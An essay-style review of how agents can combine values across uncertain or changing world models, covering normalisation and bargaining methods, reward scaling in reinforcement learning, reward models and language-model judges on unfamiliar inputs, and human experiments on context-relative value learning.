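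For values that are only ordinal, William MacAskill proposed the Borda Rule, a voting method that does not satisfy independence. In each ranking, an option scores one point for every option below it and loses one for every option above it. The agent multiplies each score by the probability of that ranking and adds up the results for each option. Under this rule, the judge should call for a retrial and the manager should hire C.

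MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda Rule to methods that always choose the option that beats every other head-to-head, if there is one. Under those methods, becoming more confident in a moral view can change the choice to an option which that view ranks lower. In one of their cases, a military commander has four options and gives some probability to each of five moral views. A popular method of this kind, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, selects option D. She then hears arguments for a view that ranks D above B, and raises its probability from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now selects B. An agent testing world models constantly changes their probabilities, so it has good reason to use a method that avoids such reversals, as the Borda Rule does.

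But the Borda Rule's ranking of two options can depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose the agent that gives its models probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 discovers a third action, Z, which is worse than Y on both models but better than X on model 2. If we count only the points an action gets for each option ranked below it, X scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and Y scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Y overtakes X, although the agent would never choose Z and hasn't changed its mind about X or Y.

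### Normalising by range or variance

If the agent has cardinal utilities, it can instead rescale each model's utilities to a common standard before averaging them. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong describes a simple theory of this kind, which he developed with Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. The agent rescales each utility function independently of the other functions and of their probabilities, then adds up the rescaled functions, weighted by probability.

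Range normalisation gives every model the same gap in value between its best and worst options. Variance normalisation gives every model the same variance, the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. To compare the two methods, suppose X is worth 10 on model 1 and 0 on model 2, while Y is worth 0 and 10 respectively, and Z is worth −4 and 5. The table shows which action each method selects as options are added.

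| Actions available | Borda Rule | Range | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | X | X |
| X, Y and Z | Y | X | X |
| X, Y, Z and an exact copy of Z | Y | X | Y |
| X, Y and a version of Z worth −6 on model 1 | Y | Y | Y |

With Z on the list, model 1's utilities run from −4 to 10, so X's lead on that model is 10/14 of the range. Multiplied by 0.6, that lead is 0.43, still more than Y's weighted lead of 0.4 on model 2. If Z is worth −6 instead, X's weighted lead falls to 0.6 × 10/16 = 0.375, and Y wins. A terrible option that nobody would choose can thus make the differences between the other options on its model count for less.

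Copying an option changes the variance of the utilities but not their range. The copy of Z adds another option in the middle of model 2's utilities, which lowers their variance and makes Y's lead on that model look larger.

Armstrong has a related worry about irrelevant information. Suppose an action is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent picks one of these at random, the variance is 0.25. Then it learns to see whether a distant star looks reddish or bluish, each equally likely, and can base its choice on the colour. It now has four policies, with expected utilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the variance halves to 0.125. If the choice matters on only one model, variance normalisation now gives that model more weight because of a detail that is irrelevant on both. Range normalisation doesn't, since the best and worst policies are still worth 1 and 0. In *intertheoretic utility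 comparison examples*, range normalisation is the only one of five methods that satisfies all the properties tested.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour variance normalisation in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They want equally probable theories to have equal influence, and give an example in which range normalisation fails badly. Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1% to an absolutist view that divides actions into the permissible and the forbidden, and forbids lying. Under range normalisation, one lie is as serious on the second view as the whole distance between those extremes is on the first, so she shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door even to save her family. Range normalisation would give the same excessive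 influence to a world model in which every outcome is either a success or a failure.

Their main argument for variance is geometrical. If there are n options, a theory's utilities are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that is indifferent between all the options has no influence and lies on the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal, so a theory's distance from that line is a natural measure of its influence. The ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Other measures of distance lead to other methods, including range normalisation. A second argument for variance is based on how much a small increase in a theory's probability improves the decision by that theory's standards.

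The table normalises utilities separately for each decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would not, because they prove that any method that does so can produce cyclic preferences. For example, three equally probable theories might give A, B and C utilities of (0, 1, 2), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0). When only two options are available, normalising gives every theory the same gap between them, so the option most theories prefer wins. B therefore beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

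One recommendation is to normalise over all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by its initial probability of facing them. Adding an option to one decision then doesn't change the normalisation, and some decisions can matter more on one theory than on another. But the agent must have probabilities for all its possible options before it learns anything, and an agent that expects to discover new kinds of outcome can't list the options those outcomes will bring.

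Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises a problem for methods that avoid comparing values between theories, including variance normalisation and the Borda Rule. In some cases, these methods prescribe a sequence of choices that has lower expected value than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person takes seriously.

### Bargaining between models

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat theories as if they were parties to a negotiation. Applied to the two world models, their method selects the action, or the lottery over actions, that maximises

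(u₁ − d₁)^0.6 × (u₂ − d₂)^0.4,

where u₁ and u₂ are its expected utilities on the two models. The numbers d₁ and d₂ are the utilities of a "disagreement point", which represents what happens if the parties reach no agreement. This product, a version of John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, needs no shared unit. Doubling all of model 2's utilities, including d₂, multiplies the product by 2^0.4 for every action, so the best action is still the best.

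The method instead needs a disagreement point. No real negotiation takes place, so no fact determines what that point should be. One option is to use the lowest utility available under each model. If only X and Y are available, this makes d₁ and d₂ both 0, and the product is largest for a lottery that gives X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4.

Adding Z, worth −4 and 5, lowers d₁ to −4 and reduces X's chance from 60% to 44%. To avoid this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that the choice of disagreement point ignore any option that is worse than another on every theory. X's chance then stays at 60%, and copies of Z make no difference either. Adding a good compromise does change the result, as it should. If the agent discovers an action worth 7 on both models, the method selects it outright.

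The method can give worse results when a decision is split into parts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a sum of money either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is evenly divided between two moral theories. On one, it is slightly better to kill, but the donation matters far more and should go to reducing extinction risk. On the other, it is slightly better to help the homeless, but not killing matters far more. If she treats this as one decision, by this method she should let two die and give to reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories. If she treats it as two decisions, she should toss a coin for each, which is worth an average of 0 on both theories.

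The method's dependence on how problems are divided is a serious drawback for an agent whose world model changes, because the agent may also change how it divides them. The method also rates tossing a coin to choose between two charities as highly as splitting a donation between them, which few people who like splitting would accept. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximising expected value is better.

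### When both valuations come from one utility function

These repairs all assume that the two valuations have unrelated units. But de Blanc's agent translates a single utility function, U, into each model. Both sets of translated utilities are in the units of U, so they seem comparable without any repair.

The temperature agent has utilities of 10 for "on target", 6 for "slightly warm" and 0 for "far too hot". Suppose it gives model 1 a probability of 0.6 and model 2 a probability of 0.4. A boost setting leads to a state that translates to "on target" on model 1 and "far too hot" on model 2, while a gentle setting leads to "slightly warm" on model 1 and "on target" on model 2. Boost is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and gentle is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6. To double the utilities on model 2 alone, the agent would have to value "on target" at both 10 and 20.

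Doubt about the models then becomes ordinary doubt about which old outcome an action amounts to. MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should treat doubt about values and doubt about facts alike where a common unit exists. Their example is a woman who thinks it would be wrong to eat a chicken if chickens are persons. She isn't sure whether they are, and she doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat the chicken.

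Rankings also benefit from a common origin, because the old outcomes can serve as grades, like the stars that reviewers give hotels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that shared grades allow an escape from Arrow's theorem, for example by ranking options by their median grade, but that the impossibility returns if voters may have very different thresholds for each grade. Two rankings translated from one original have the same thresholds. But the ranking still doesn't settle the choice between boost and gentle, because neither dominates the other. The median grade doesn't help with two models, because it is always the grade under the model with a probability above one half.

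Translation also limits how much an improbable model can matter. Every translated utility is an average of old ones, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. A model with 1% probability can therefore add at most 1% of that range to the difference in expected utility between two actions.

This protection disappears when a new model contains outcomes that the old one lacked. Suppose the old model covered only worlds with one inhabitant, and U was that person's welfare. The agent then learns that there may be billions of people. It could extend U to their total welfare or to their average welfare. Both extensions agree with U on every old outcome, so they share its unit. Suppose the agent must now choose between a world of eight billion people with a welfare of 5 each and a world of four billion with a welfare of 6 each. The first is better by 16 billion in total, and the second is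 better by 1 on average. Even if the agent is 99% sure that the average is what matters, it will choose the first world, because the probability-weighted difference is 160 million for the total and only 0.99 for the average.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the same two theories to show that the result depends on where the theories are assumed to agree. Total welfare decides almost everything if they agree about worlds with one person, while average welfare does if they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people. The original utility function covered only the one-person worlds, so it gives no reason to extend that agreement rather than another. Even if theories need not have equal influence, the function doesn't show that the stakes really are higher on the total-welfare theory. The shared-unit argument therefore works for outcomes the agent can translate, but doesn't settle the comparison for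 outcomes it has to value afresh.

It doesn't apply at all if designers rebuild the agent's values separately inside each model. Suppose they fit Bradley–Terry scores to people's choices between outcomes, described first in model 1's terms and then in model 2's. If people pick the better of two outcomes 88% of the time with the first description and 73% with the second, the gap between the scores is 2 on model 1 and 1 on model 2. The same improvement then counts for half as much on model 2, only because people found model 2's terms harder to understand.

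The designers could correct this by assigning utilities of 0 and 10 to two outcomes that both models contain, such as "far too hot" and "on target". A commenter on Armstrong's essay proposed a similar method for moral theories, making one dollar worth the same on all of them. But as the commenter acknowledged, this can go badly wrong for a theory on which dollars hardly matter. Raising the dollar's value to match the other theories multiplies all of that theory's other values by an enormous number. The difference between the two chosen outcomes therefore has to matter on every model, and an agent that has kept its original utilities can use them to check whether it does.

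## Learning systems trained on differences or comparisons instead of scores

Multiplying every reward by a thousand doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can stop a neural network from learning that behaviour. A network learns by adjusting its weights in proportion to its errors, and larger rewards produce larger errors. A network tuned for a game scored in single points will therefore make adjustments that are far too large in a game scored in thousands. Researchers have looked for training methods whose success doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of the rewards, and some have built systems that learn only differences or comparisons.

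### Reward clipping and PopArt

In 2015, the DQN system learned to play a wide range of Atari video games with a single set of learning settings. To make this possible, its designers clipped the rewards, counting anything above 1 as 1 and anything below −1 as −1. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where every reward is already within that range. But van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that in Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost can earn 1,600, and clipping turns both rewards into 1. Two pellets then count for twice as much as a 1,600-point ghost, although the ghost earns 32 times as many points as the two pellets together. Even a ranking of single rewards would put the ghost above the pellet, so clipping keeps less information than a ranking does.

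Their alternative, PopArt, keeps the sizes of rewards and changes only the scale on which the network learns them. The network produces a normalised value g(x) for each input x, and the system converts this into an ordinary value:

f(x) = σ · g(x) + μ.

Here μ and σ are running estimates of the average and spread of the values that the network is trying to predict. As the agent gets better at the game, those values grow and the system has to update μ and σ. Updating them alone would change every prediction. Suppose σ is 10, μ is 0 and g is 0.5 for some position, so the predicted value is 5. If σ rises to 100 and μ to 20, the prediction jumps to 70, although the agent has learned nothing new about that position. PopArt corrects the network's last layer at the same moment, so that

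g_new = (σ · g + μ − μ_new) / σ_new = (5 − 20) / 100 = −0.15,

and the prediction is 100 × (−0.15) + 20 = 5, as before. The heating agent's rule "accept anything above 0.5" needed the same kind of repair when the agent rescaled its utilities.

In a small test, a network learned to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into ordinary numbers, but every thousandth example was 65,535. When the system rescaled without correcting the last layer, each 65,535 badly worsened the network's predictions for the small numbers. The network performed much better with the correction.

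Van Hasselt and colleagues then tried PopArt on 57 Atari games, using an improved version of DQN. With raw rewards, the typical size of the learning signal differed between games by more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping reduced this to almost four, and PopArt to less than two. With PopArt and no clipping, the agent started hunting ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. It did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games, with a median improvement of 0.4% and a mean improvement of 34%.

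Training on the true rewards didn't always raise the score. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to shoot down a mothership quickly for many points, while the clipped agent shot at everything that moved and scored more in the long run. Both agents planned only a dozen or so seconds ahead, so the PopArt agent pursued the right quantity over too short a period.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) applied the method to an agent trained on all 57 Atari games together. Its median score was 110% of a human player's with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped ones. A comparable agent without PopArt barely reached 60% with clipped rewards and was close to 0% with unclipped ones. However, *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that clipping produced a higher mean score than other scaling methods, and explained that collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size,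 happens to work well in many Atari games. An agent can't rely on this in other environments.

### Learning differences directly

Many learning systems have two parts. One part, the policy, chooses actions. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each state, and the policy uses these estimates to work out whether an action went better than expected. Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026), in *Relative Value Learning*, replaced the usual critic with one that takes two states, s and t, and returns the difference between their values:

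Δ(s, t) = V(s) − V(t).

An ordinary critic learns from the Bellman equation, according to which a state's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. Subtracting the equation for t from the equation for s gives a rule that contains only differences:

Δ(s, t) = r(s) − r(t) + γ · E[Δ(s′, t′)],

where s′ and t′ are the next states, r is the expected immediate reward and E is an average over the possible next states. Take the robot that goes from its hall through a workshop, where it earns 10, to its dock. With γ at 0.9, the workshop is worth 10 and the hall 9. The rule gives

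Δ(workshop, hall) = 10 − 0 + 0.9 × Δ(dock, workshop) = 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = 1,

which is the correct difference. Höftmann and colleagues prove that each application of the rule multiplies the largest error by at most γ. An error of 10 falls to 9 and then to 8.1, so the estimates approach the true differences from any starting point.

The zero point is harder to remove. A final state such as the dock has a value of zero by definition, so Δ(dock, workshop) is the workshop's full value with the sign reversed, and the critic isn't meant to estimate full values. The method therefore uses the last reward the robot received, 10, and replaces Δ(dock, workshop) with Δ(workshop, workshop) − 10, which is −10.

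The policy needs the zero as well. It judges an action by its advantage, which for a single step is

r + γV(s′) − V(s).

If every value is too low by the same amount C, the two errors don't quite cancel, because only one of them is discounted. The advantage comes out too high by (1 − γ)C. The simplest version of the method sets the value of the first state in each recorded sequence to zero, so C is that state's true value. With γ at 0.9 and a first state worth 2, every one-step advantage is 0.2 too high. Since the error is the same whichever action the agent takes, it doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction on average, but it makes learning noisier. Höftmann and colleagues reduced the noise by comparing the starting states of all the sequences in a batch and giving each a suitable offset, which put the differences back on a common scale. The agent learned better with this step in most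 games, though in a few it did as well without it.

Höftmann and colleagues tested the relative critic on 49 Atari games against PPO, a widely used learning algorithm with an ordinary critic. Each system had ten runs of 40 million frames per game. The relative critic had the higher average score in 30 games. If each game were a coin toss, it would win 30 or more about 8% of the time. Some of the wins were also tiny, such as 94.8 to 94.6 in Boxing. A few differences were large. The relative critic scored about 139,000 to PPO's 37,000 in Video Pinball, but about 1,200 to PPO's 4,400 in Centipede. Höftmann and colleagues call the performance "competitive", and these results don't support a stronger claim.

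One reason the results are so similar may be that the two critics store nearly the same thing. The relative critic turns each state into a list of features h(s), subtracts one list from the other and applies a single set of weights w:

Δ(s, t) = w · (h(s) − h(t)) = w · h(s) − w · h(t).

So the network contains a number for every state, w · h(s), but its training never determines what constant to add to all of them. The method doesn't remove the unit either, since rewards ten times larger would still produce differences ten times larger. PopArt adjusts both the zero and the unit but keeps a score for every action.

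All these experiments test changes of scale rather than changes of ontology. The agents saw the same kinds of screen, used the same controls and played by the same rules throughout, so their values never had to be translated into a new world model.

### Reward models that meet unfamiliar inputs

Reward models are more relevant to the question, because developers often use them on inputs unlike their training data. A reward model is a network that predicts which of a system's outputs people would prefer, and developers train the system to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) is an early example of using deep networks to learn rewards from comparisons.

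Researchers describe reward models as "pairwise" or "pointwise", but the words can refer to the training data (comparisons or ratings), the output (a verdict on two answers side by side or a number for one answer alone), or whether the network stores a score for a single answer. The most common reward model learns from comparisons but gives each answer its own number, by fitting Bradley–Terry scores.

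The claim that pairwise models generalise better is about models that output a comparison instead of a score. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, argue that a model that only has to pick the better of two answers doesn't need scores that are consistent across every kind of question, so it has less to get wrong when the questions change. Their pairwise model reads both answers and outputs yes or no to whether one is better. They trained it and an ordinary scoring model on about 262,000 human comparisons, then tested how often each model's choices matched people's.

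| Test questions | Pairwise, one order | Pairwise, other order | Pairwise, both orders combined | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 68.3% | 68.4% | 69.5% | 65.8% |
| Unlike the training data | 74.4% | 70.5% | 74.4% | 70.9% |

The pairwise model outperformed the scoring model by 3.7 percentage points on familiar questions and 3.5 on unfamiliar ones. If comparing answers protected a model against unfamiliar inputs, this lead should have grown. The order in which the pairwise model read the answers made almost no difference on familiar questions, but it made a difference of 3.9 points on unfamiliar ones, where the model did slightly worse than the scoring model in the less favourable order. Some of the pairwise model's lead may come from answering in words, as language models normally do, while the scoring model had a new output layer for producing numbers.

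A model that judges by comparison also needs something to compare each answer with. When Xu and colleagues used their model to train a language model, the reward for an answer was its probability of beating a reference answer to the same question, so the reference acted as a zero point. In their tests on a small model, using a single randomly generated answer as the reference led to an overall score of 39.2, using the worst of five led to 40.1, and using the best of thirty led to 41.7. They think the worst of five did better than the single random answer because it is more consistently bad. The quality of a single random answer varies from question to question, so beating it means different things.

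Rewarding the probability of winning also compresses large differences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 3 gives a 95% chance of winning and a lead of 6 gives 99.8%. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage because the language model gains little from extreme scores that may be mistakes. But an agent that has to weigh a small chance of a great improvement needs to know how great the improvement is, and the compression discards that information.

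In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues compared two reward models for videos of rare driving accidents, such as a car spinning on the spot. Both models used the same frozen image-recognition network and learned from comparisons between pictures of vehicles, but one looked at two pictures together and the other scored each picture separately. The researchers built the comparisons without human judges. Their video generator produces less realistic vehicles when it receives guidance on only every second or fourth frame, so they knew in advance which picture should be better. On test pictures, the model that looked at two pictures together chose correctly 95% of the time, and the model that scored them separately did so 91% of the time.

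This comparison is cleaner than the one between Xu and colleagues' models, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about unfamiliar inputs. First, Zhang and colleagues don't describe the test pictures as different in kind from the training ones. They did use both models to train the generator on five unusual scenarios, and the pictures they show look better with pairwise rewards, but they report no measurements. Second, the scoring model had to keep its scores between 0 and 1. Two scores could differ by at most 1, so the model could never assign a picture more than a 73% chance of being the better one, however obvious the difference. That restriction may have hindered its training.

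The rewards in this system also show that a purely comparative record leaves out absolute quality. For each scenario, the generator makes 16 videos, and a video's reward depends on how many of the other 15 it beats, so 16 poor videos can receive the same rewards as 16 good ones. Zhang and colleagues note that the rewards can't be compared between groups, so to measure progress they had to compare each new version of the generator with the original.

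### Scores learned from comparisons

A model that scores answers separately can also do well on difficult tests. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, trained a language model to write criteria for each question and score one answer at a time. Because they had only comparisons to train on, they rewarded the model for scoring the preferred answer above the rejected answer's average score, and the rejected answer below the preferred answer's average score. They compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained from the same language model, Qwen3-8B, on the same data.

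| Test | Untrained model | Bradley–Terry scores | Scores from written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 78.1% | 86.3% | 84.3% |
| RM-Bench | 71.0% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| RM-Bench, hard questions only | 62.8% | 56.2% | 74.7% |

RM-Bench varies the style of the answers to test whether a model still recognises the better content. The Bradley–Terry model did slightly worse on it than the model it started from. The two trained models used the same data and the same form of output, but they differed by 8 points on one test and by more than 18 on its hard questions. The gaps of about 4 points between pairwise and scoring models are small next to these differences. The result doesn't show that scoring beats comparing, because both trained models learned from comparisons and gave single scores.

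Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain that a Bradley–Terry model learns the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to those in the data, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. If no set of scores fits every pair, the result depends on which pairs people compared most, so adding copies of one answer could change the order of two others.

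Their guarantee that the model recovers the true preferences covers only the pairs that occur in the data. They also find that how quickly the model learns depends on how decisively people prefer one item to another and how well the comparisons connect the items. Suppose people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. The data then determine the difference in score within each pair, but adding 100 to the scores of both C and D would fit the data just as well. Comparing B with C would show how the two pairs' scores relate. A new outcome initially has no comparisons connecting it to the others, so its score depends on which outcomes the network treats as similar to it.

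Learning from comparisons does not by itself protect a model when the data change. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one set of preferences and tested them on others of the same general kind, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A small model learned from human comparisons and then labelled comparisons to train a larger one, which was supposed to outperform its teacher. One larger model beat its teacher by 1.48 points on familiar data but by only 0.52 on an unfamiliar dataset. Another method gained 9.95 and 6.25 points on two unfamiliar datasets but lost 15.67 points on the familiar one.

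The remedy was to penalise the larger model during training for excessive changes to the internal features it uses to describe its inputs. Protecting these features gave the best or equal-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods, though in one case the larger model still ended up 2.61 points below its teacher on unfamiliar data. Every model in the study learned from comparisons and produced single scores, so the study provides no evidence for one format over another.

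### Language models as judges

Developers also use general-purpose language models to judge answers. They can ask the same trained model to compare two answers or to rate each one, which isolates the effect of asking for a comparison instead of a score.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily irrelevant features sway such a judge. After recording which of two answers the judge preferred, they told another model to rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, long-winded or flattering style without changing the facts, including any mistakes. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two, but in only 9% when it rated each from 1 to 7. The pattern was the same for all four judges, which were open models from 2024 with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Much stronger recent models may be harder to sway.

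In another test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. Judges that rated the answers separately gave both the same score in 85–93% of pairs. Judges that compared the answers could declare a tie, but did so in only 2–7% of pairs.

A judge that gave every answer a 4 would be stable but not accurate. Tripathi and colleagues have some evidence that this doesn't explain the stability of the ratings, because they also paired a correct answer with one that broke the formatting instructions. When they made the faulty answer more assertive, the accuracy of the ratings stayed about the same, while the accuracy of direct comparisons fell sharply.

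But separate ratings can miss differences between answers. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four answers to each of 1,097 questions, varying qualities such as formality and technical detail, and then reworded the question so that each answer in turn was the right one. For example, a lawyer's definition of armed robbery is right for someone who asks for legal precision and wrong for a talk to teenagers. Qwen2.5-7B ranked the right answer above a wrong one 58% of the time when it considered the answers together, but only 44% of the time when it rated them one by one. The second figure is worse than guessing only because the test counts a tie as a mistake, so the model must often have given both answers the same rating.

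These two results are consistent because seeing answers side by side draws a judge's attention to differences in style, which helps when style matters and misleads the judge when it doesn't. After an ontology shift, an agent may not know which differences matter. For example, a judge comparing a carbon-12 diamond with a carbon-13 diamond may find a reason to prefer one, even though its designers would have considered them equally good.

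Zhou and Li's other results show that scoring answers separately needn't make a model bad at telling them apart. Of the 24 reward models they tested, the most accurate at pairwise comparisons, at 70%, was a specialised model that scores each answer separately. No model picked the right answer out of four more than 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Comparisons can also contradict each other. Tripathi and colleagues found that when an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model preferred answer A to B and B to C, it failed to prefer A to C in 10.8% of cases. The rate was 7.6% for a 70-billion-parameter version. When the models ranked three answers at once, replacing one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7–17% of cases, depending on the model and the order of presentation. Neither problem can occur if each answer is given a fixed score on its own.

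The table separates what each kind of system learned from, what it produced and what it stored.

| System | Training data | Output | Stored for a single item |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopArt agent of van Hasselt and colleagues | Rewards | A value for each action | A score with an adjustable zero and unit |
| Critic of Höftmann and colleagues | Rewards | A difference between two states | A score with an undetermined zero |
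| Pairwise models of Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues | Comparisons | A verdict on two items | No separate score |
| Scoring models in the same two studies | Comparisons | A score for each item | A score |
| Models of Jian and colleagues and Le and colleagues | Comparisons | A score for each answer | A score, which the first works out from written criteria |
| Judges of Tripathi and colleagues | General training | A verdict or a rating, on request | The same network either way |

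None of these reward-model studies tests training on comparisons against training on ratings while keeping everything else the same. They vary the output instead. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent should record its values as comparisons, and better evidence about how to query a network that has already learned values. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* varied the data, but not the world model.

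### How far unfamiliar inputs resemble a new ontology

De Blanc's crisis doesn't arise for a reward model, because even an unfamiliar input is still text that the model can score. The problem is that the model gives every input a score, even when its training provides no basis for one.

The resemblance is closer for splintering. If the better answers in the training data also tended to sound more confident, then a model that ranks answers by confidence and one that ranks them by correctness fit the data equally well. They disagree only when someone writes a confident answer that is wrong. Armstrong's faces and captions left the same ambiguity. Comparing answers side by side didn't reveal which feature the designers intended, and in tests by Tripathi and colleagues it made judges more likely to follow the wrong one. Zhou and Li's benchmark resembles an outcome that splits. One request becomes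 four, each with a different best answer, and a general preference for good answers doesn't determine which answer is best for which request.

A network's features are the closest thing it has to an ontology, because it represents whatever it values in terms of them. Le and colleagues improved results on unfamiliar data by keeping those features close to what they had been, which limits a change of ontology rather than carrying values through one. No one in these experiments gave a network new features and then translated its old values into them, so there was no translation map on which rankings and utilities could differ. The experiments also didn't test cases where outcomes merge or dynamics change.

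The two kinds of change also call for different standards of success. Xu and colleagues had their unfamiliar questions labelled under their own rules, so a wrong answer was a failure to do what the designers wanted. Le and colleagues used datasets from different groups of annotators, who may have followed different policies about what counts as helpful or harmless. A model that scores badly on a second group's preferences may still have preserved the first group's.

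## Experiments on people and animals that learn values relative to a context

Psychologists have come closer to a direct test with people and animals. Subjects first learn how good options are in fixed pairs, choosing between A and B or between C and D. The experimenters then offer a choice between A and C, which have never appeared together. If a subject remembers A only as "much better than B", the memory is correct but may lead to the wrong choice, because C could be better still. Relative and absolute memories lead to the same choices within the original pairs, so experimenters need new pairs to tell which kind the subject has stored.

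### Recombining pairs

In *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017) had people choose between pairs of abstract symbols. Each symbol paid three cents with a fixed probability, and after every choice people saw the outcomes for both symbols. In one experiment, 21 people learned two pairs. In one pair, A paid 60% of the time and B 10%; in the other, C paid 80% of the time and D 70%. After 40 trials with each pair, people preferred the better symbol in both. When A and C appeared together, they tended to choose A, although C paid more often.

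The model that Klein and colleagues favour stores one number for each pair, the expected difference between its two payoffs. A is better than its partner by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and C is better than its partner by only 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, so someone who goes by these numbers picks A. Both differences are accurate. The mistake is to compare them as though B and D were equally good. D is in fact better than B by 0.6, and with that one extra number the differences give the right answer:

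C − A = 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2.

Reward models have the same gap when people have compared A with B and C with D but have never compared across the pairs.

Klein and colleagues had already run two experiments, with 30 and 24 people, that varied the symbols' payoffs and their partners separately. In one comparison, A paid 70% of the time and its partner B paid 50%, while C paid 50% and its partner D paid 30%. A and C each paid 20 percentage points more often than their partners, and when people first chose between A and C, they picked A no more often than chance. In another comparison, two symbols both paid 70% of the time, and people preferred the one whose partner paid 20% to the one whose partner paid 50%. Confusion from the sudden change of pairs might explain the first result, but it wouldn't explain this preference, which took up to ten trials to fade as people learned from the new pair.

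The relative model assigned an average probability of 62–63% to the options people chose on these first trials. A model that learned each symbol's own payoff assigned them 42–43%, which is worse than guessing.

The group of 24 did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards, rose when the chosen symbol paid and fell when the other one did, as expected if it tracked the difference between the two. Klein and colleagues found no signal that could have updated the absolute values of both symbols, though they note the brain may represent absolute values too briefly for a scanner to detect.

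### Gains, losses and stakes

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), 60 participants learned about four pairs of symbols. They could gain €1 in one pair, gain 10 cents in another, lose 10 cents in the third and lose €1 in the fourth. The better symbol in each pair had a 75% chance of the good result, and the worse one had a 25% chance. Participants then chose between all possible pairings of the eight symbols, without seeing any results.

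During learning, people chose correctly almost as often for small stakes as for large ones. The gap was 10 percentage points among the 20 people who saw only the result of their own choice, and 5 points among the other 40, who saw the results of both options on half the trials. Whether a pair involved gains or losses made no significant difference.

The new pairings produced some expensive mistakes. The better symbol from the 10-cent gain pair is worth 7.5 cents on average, and the worse symbol from the €1 gain pair is worth 25 cents. Over all the pairings, people chose the 7.5-cent symbol 71% of the time it appeared and the 25-cent symbol only 41% of the time. They also chose the better symbol from the 10-cent loss pair, which loses money on average, more often than the worse symbol from the 10-cent gain pair, by 56% to 42%. (The article prints these two percentages the other way round,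 which must be a slip, because its text describes the opposite result.)

A short calculation reproduces the first mistake. Suppose people subtract the average value in a symbol's context and divide by the range of values there:

relative value = (value − context average) / (best value − worst value).

The €1 gain pair has values of 75 and 25 cents, so its average and range are both 50, and the worse symbol gets (25 − 50)/50 = −0.5. The 10-cent gain pair has values of 7.5 and 2.5 cents, so its average and range are both 5, and the better symbol gets (7.5 − 5)/5 = +0.5. The better symbol in the 10-cent pair therefore scores higher than the worse symbol in the €1 pair, though it is worth less than a third as much.

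People learned values that were only partly relative. Bavard and colleagues compared five models, and the best, called HYBRID, counts each result partly in euros and partly on a relative scale, where the better result in a context is always 1 and the worse is always 0. When they fitted HYBRID to people's choices between newly paired symbols, the weight on the relative scale averaged about 0.5. The table shows what a learner with that weight would learn to expect from each symbol.

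| Symbol | Average in euros | Average on the relative scale | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better, €1 gain | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Worse, €1 gain | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Better, 10-cent gain | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Worse, 10-cent gain | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Better, 10-cent loss | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Worse, 10-cent loss | −0.075 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Better, €1 loss | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
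| Worse, €1 loss | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

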